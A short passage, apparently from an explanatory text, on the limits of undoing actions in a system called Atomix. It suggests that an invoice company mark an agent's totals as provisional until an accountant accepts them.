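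Undoing an action becomes less useful once other people have acted on the result. Atomix lets reversible actions take effect immediately, so others may see them before the software cancels them. The invoice company could reduce this risk by marking the agent's totals as provisional until the accountant accepts them, so that the finance director knows not to rely on them yet.
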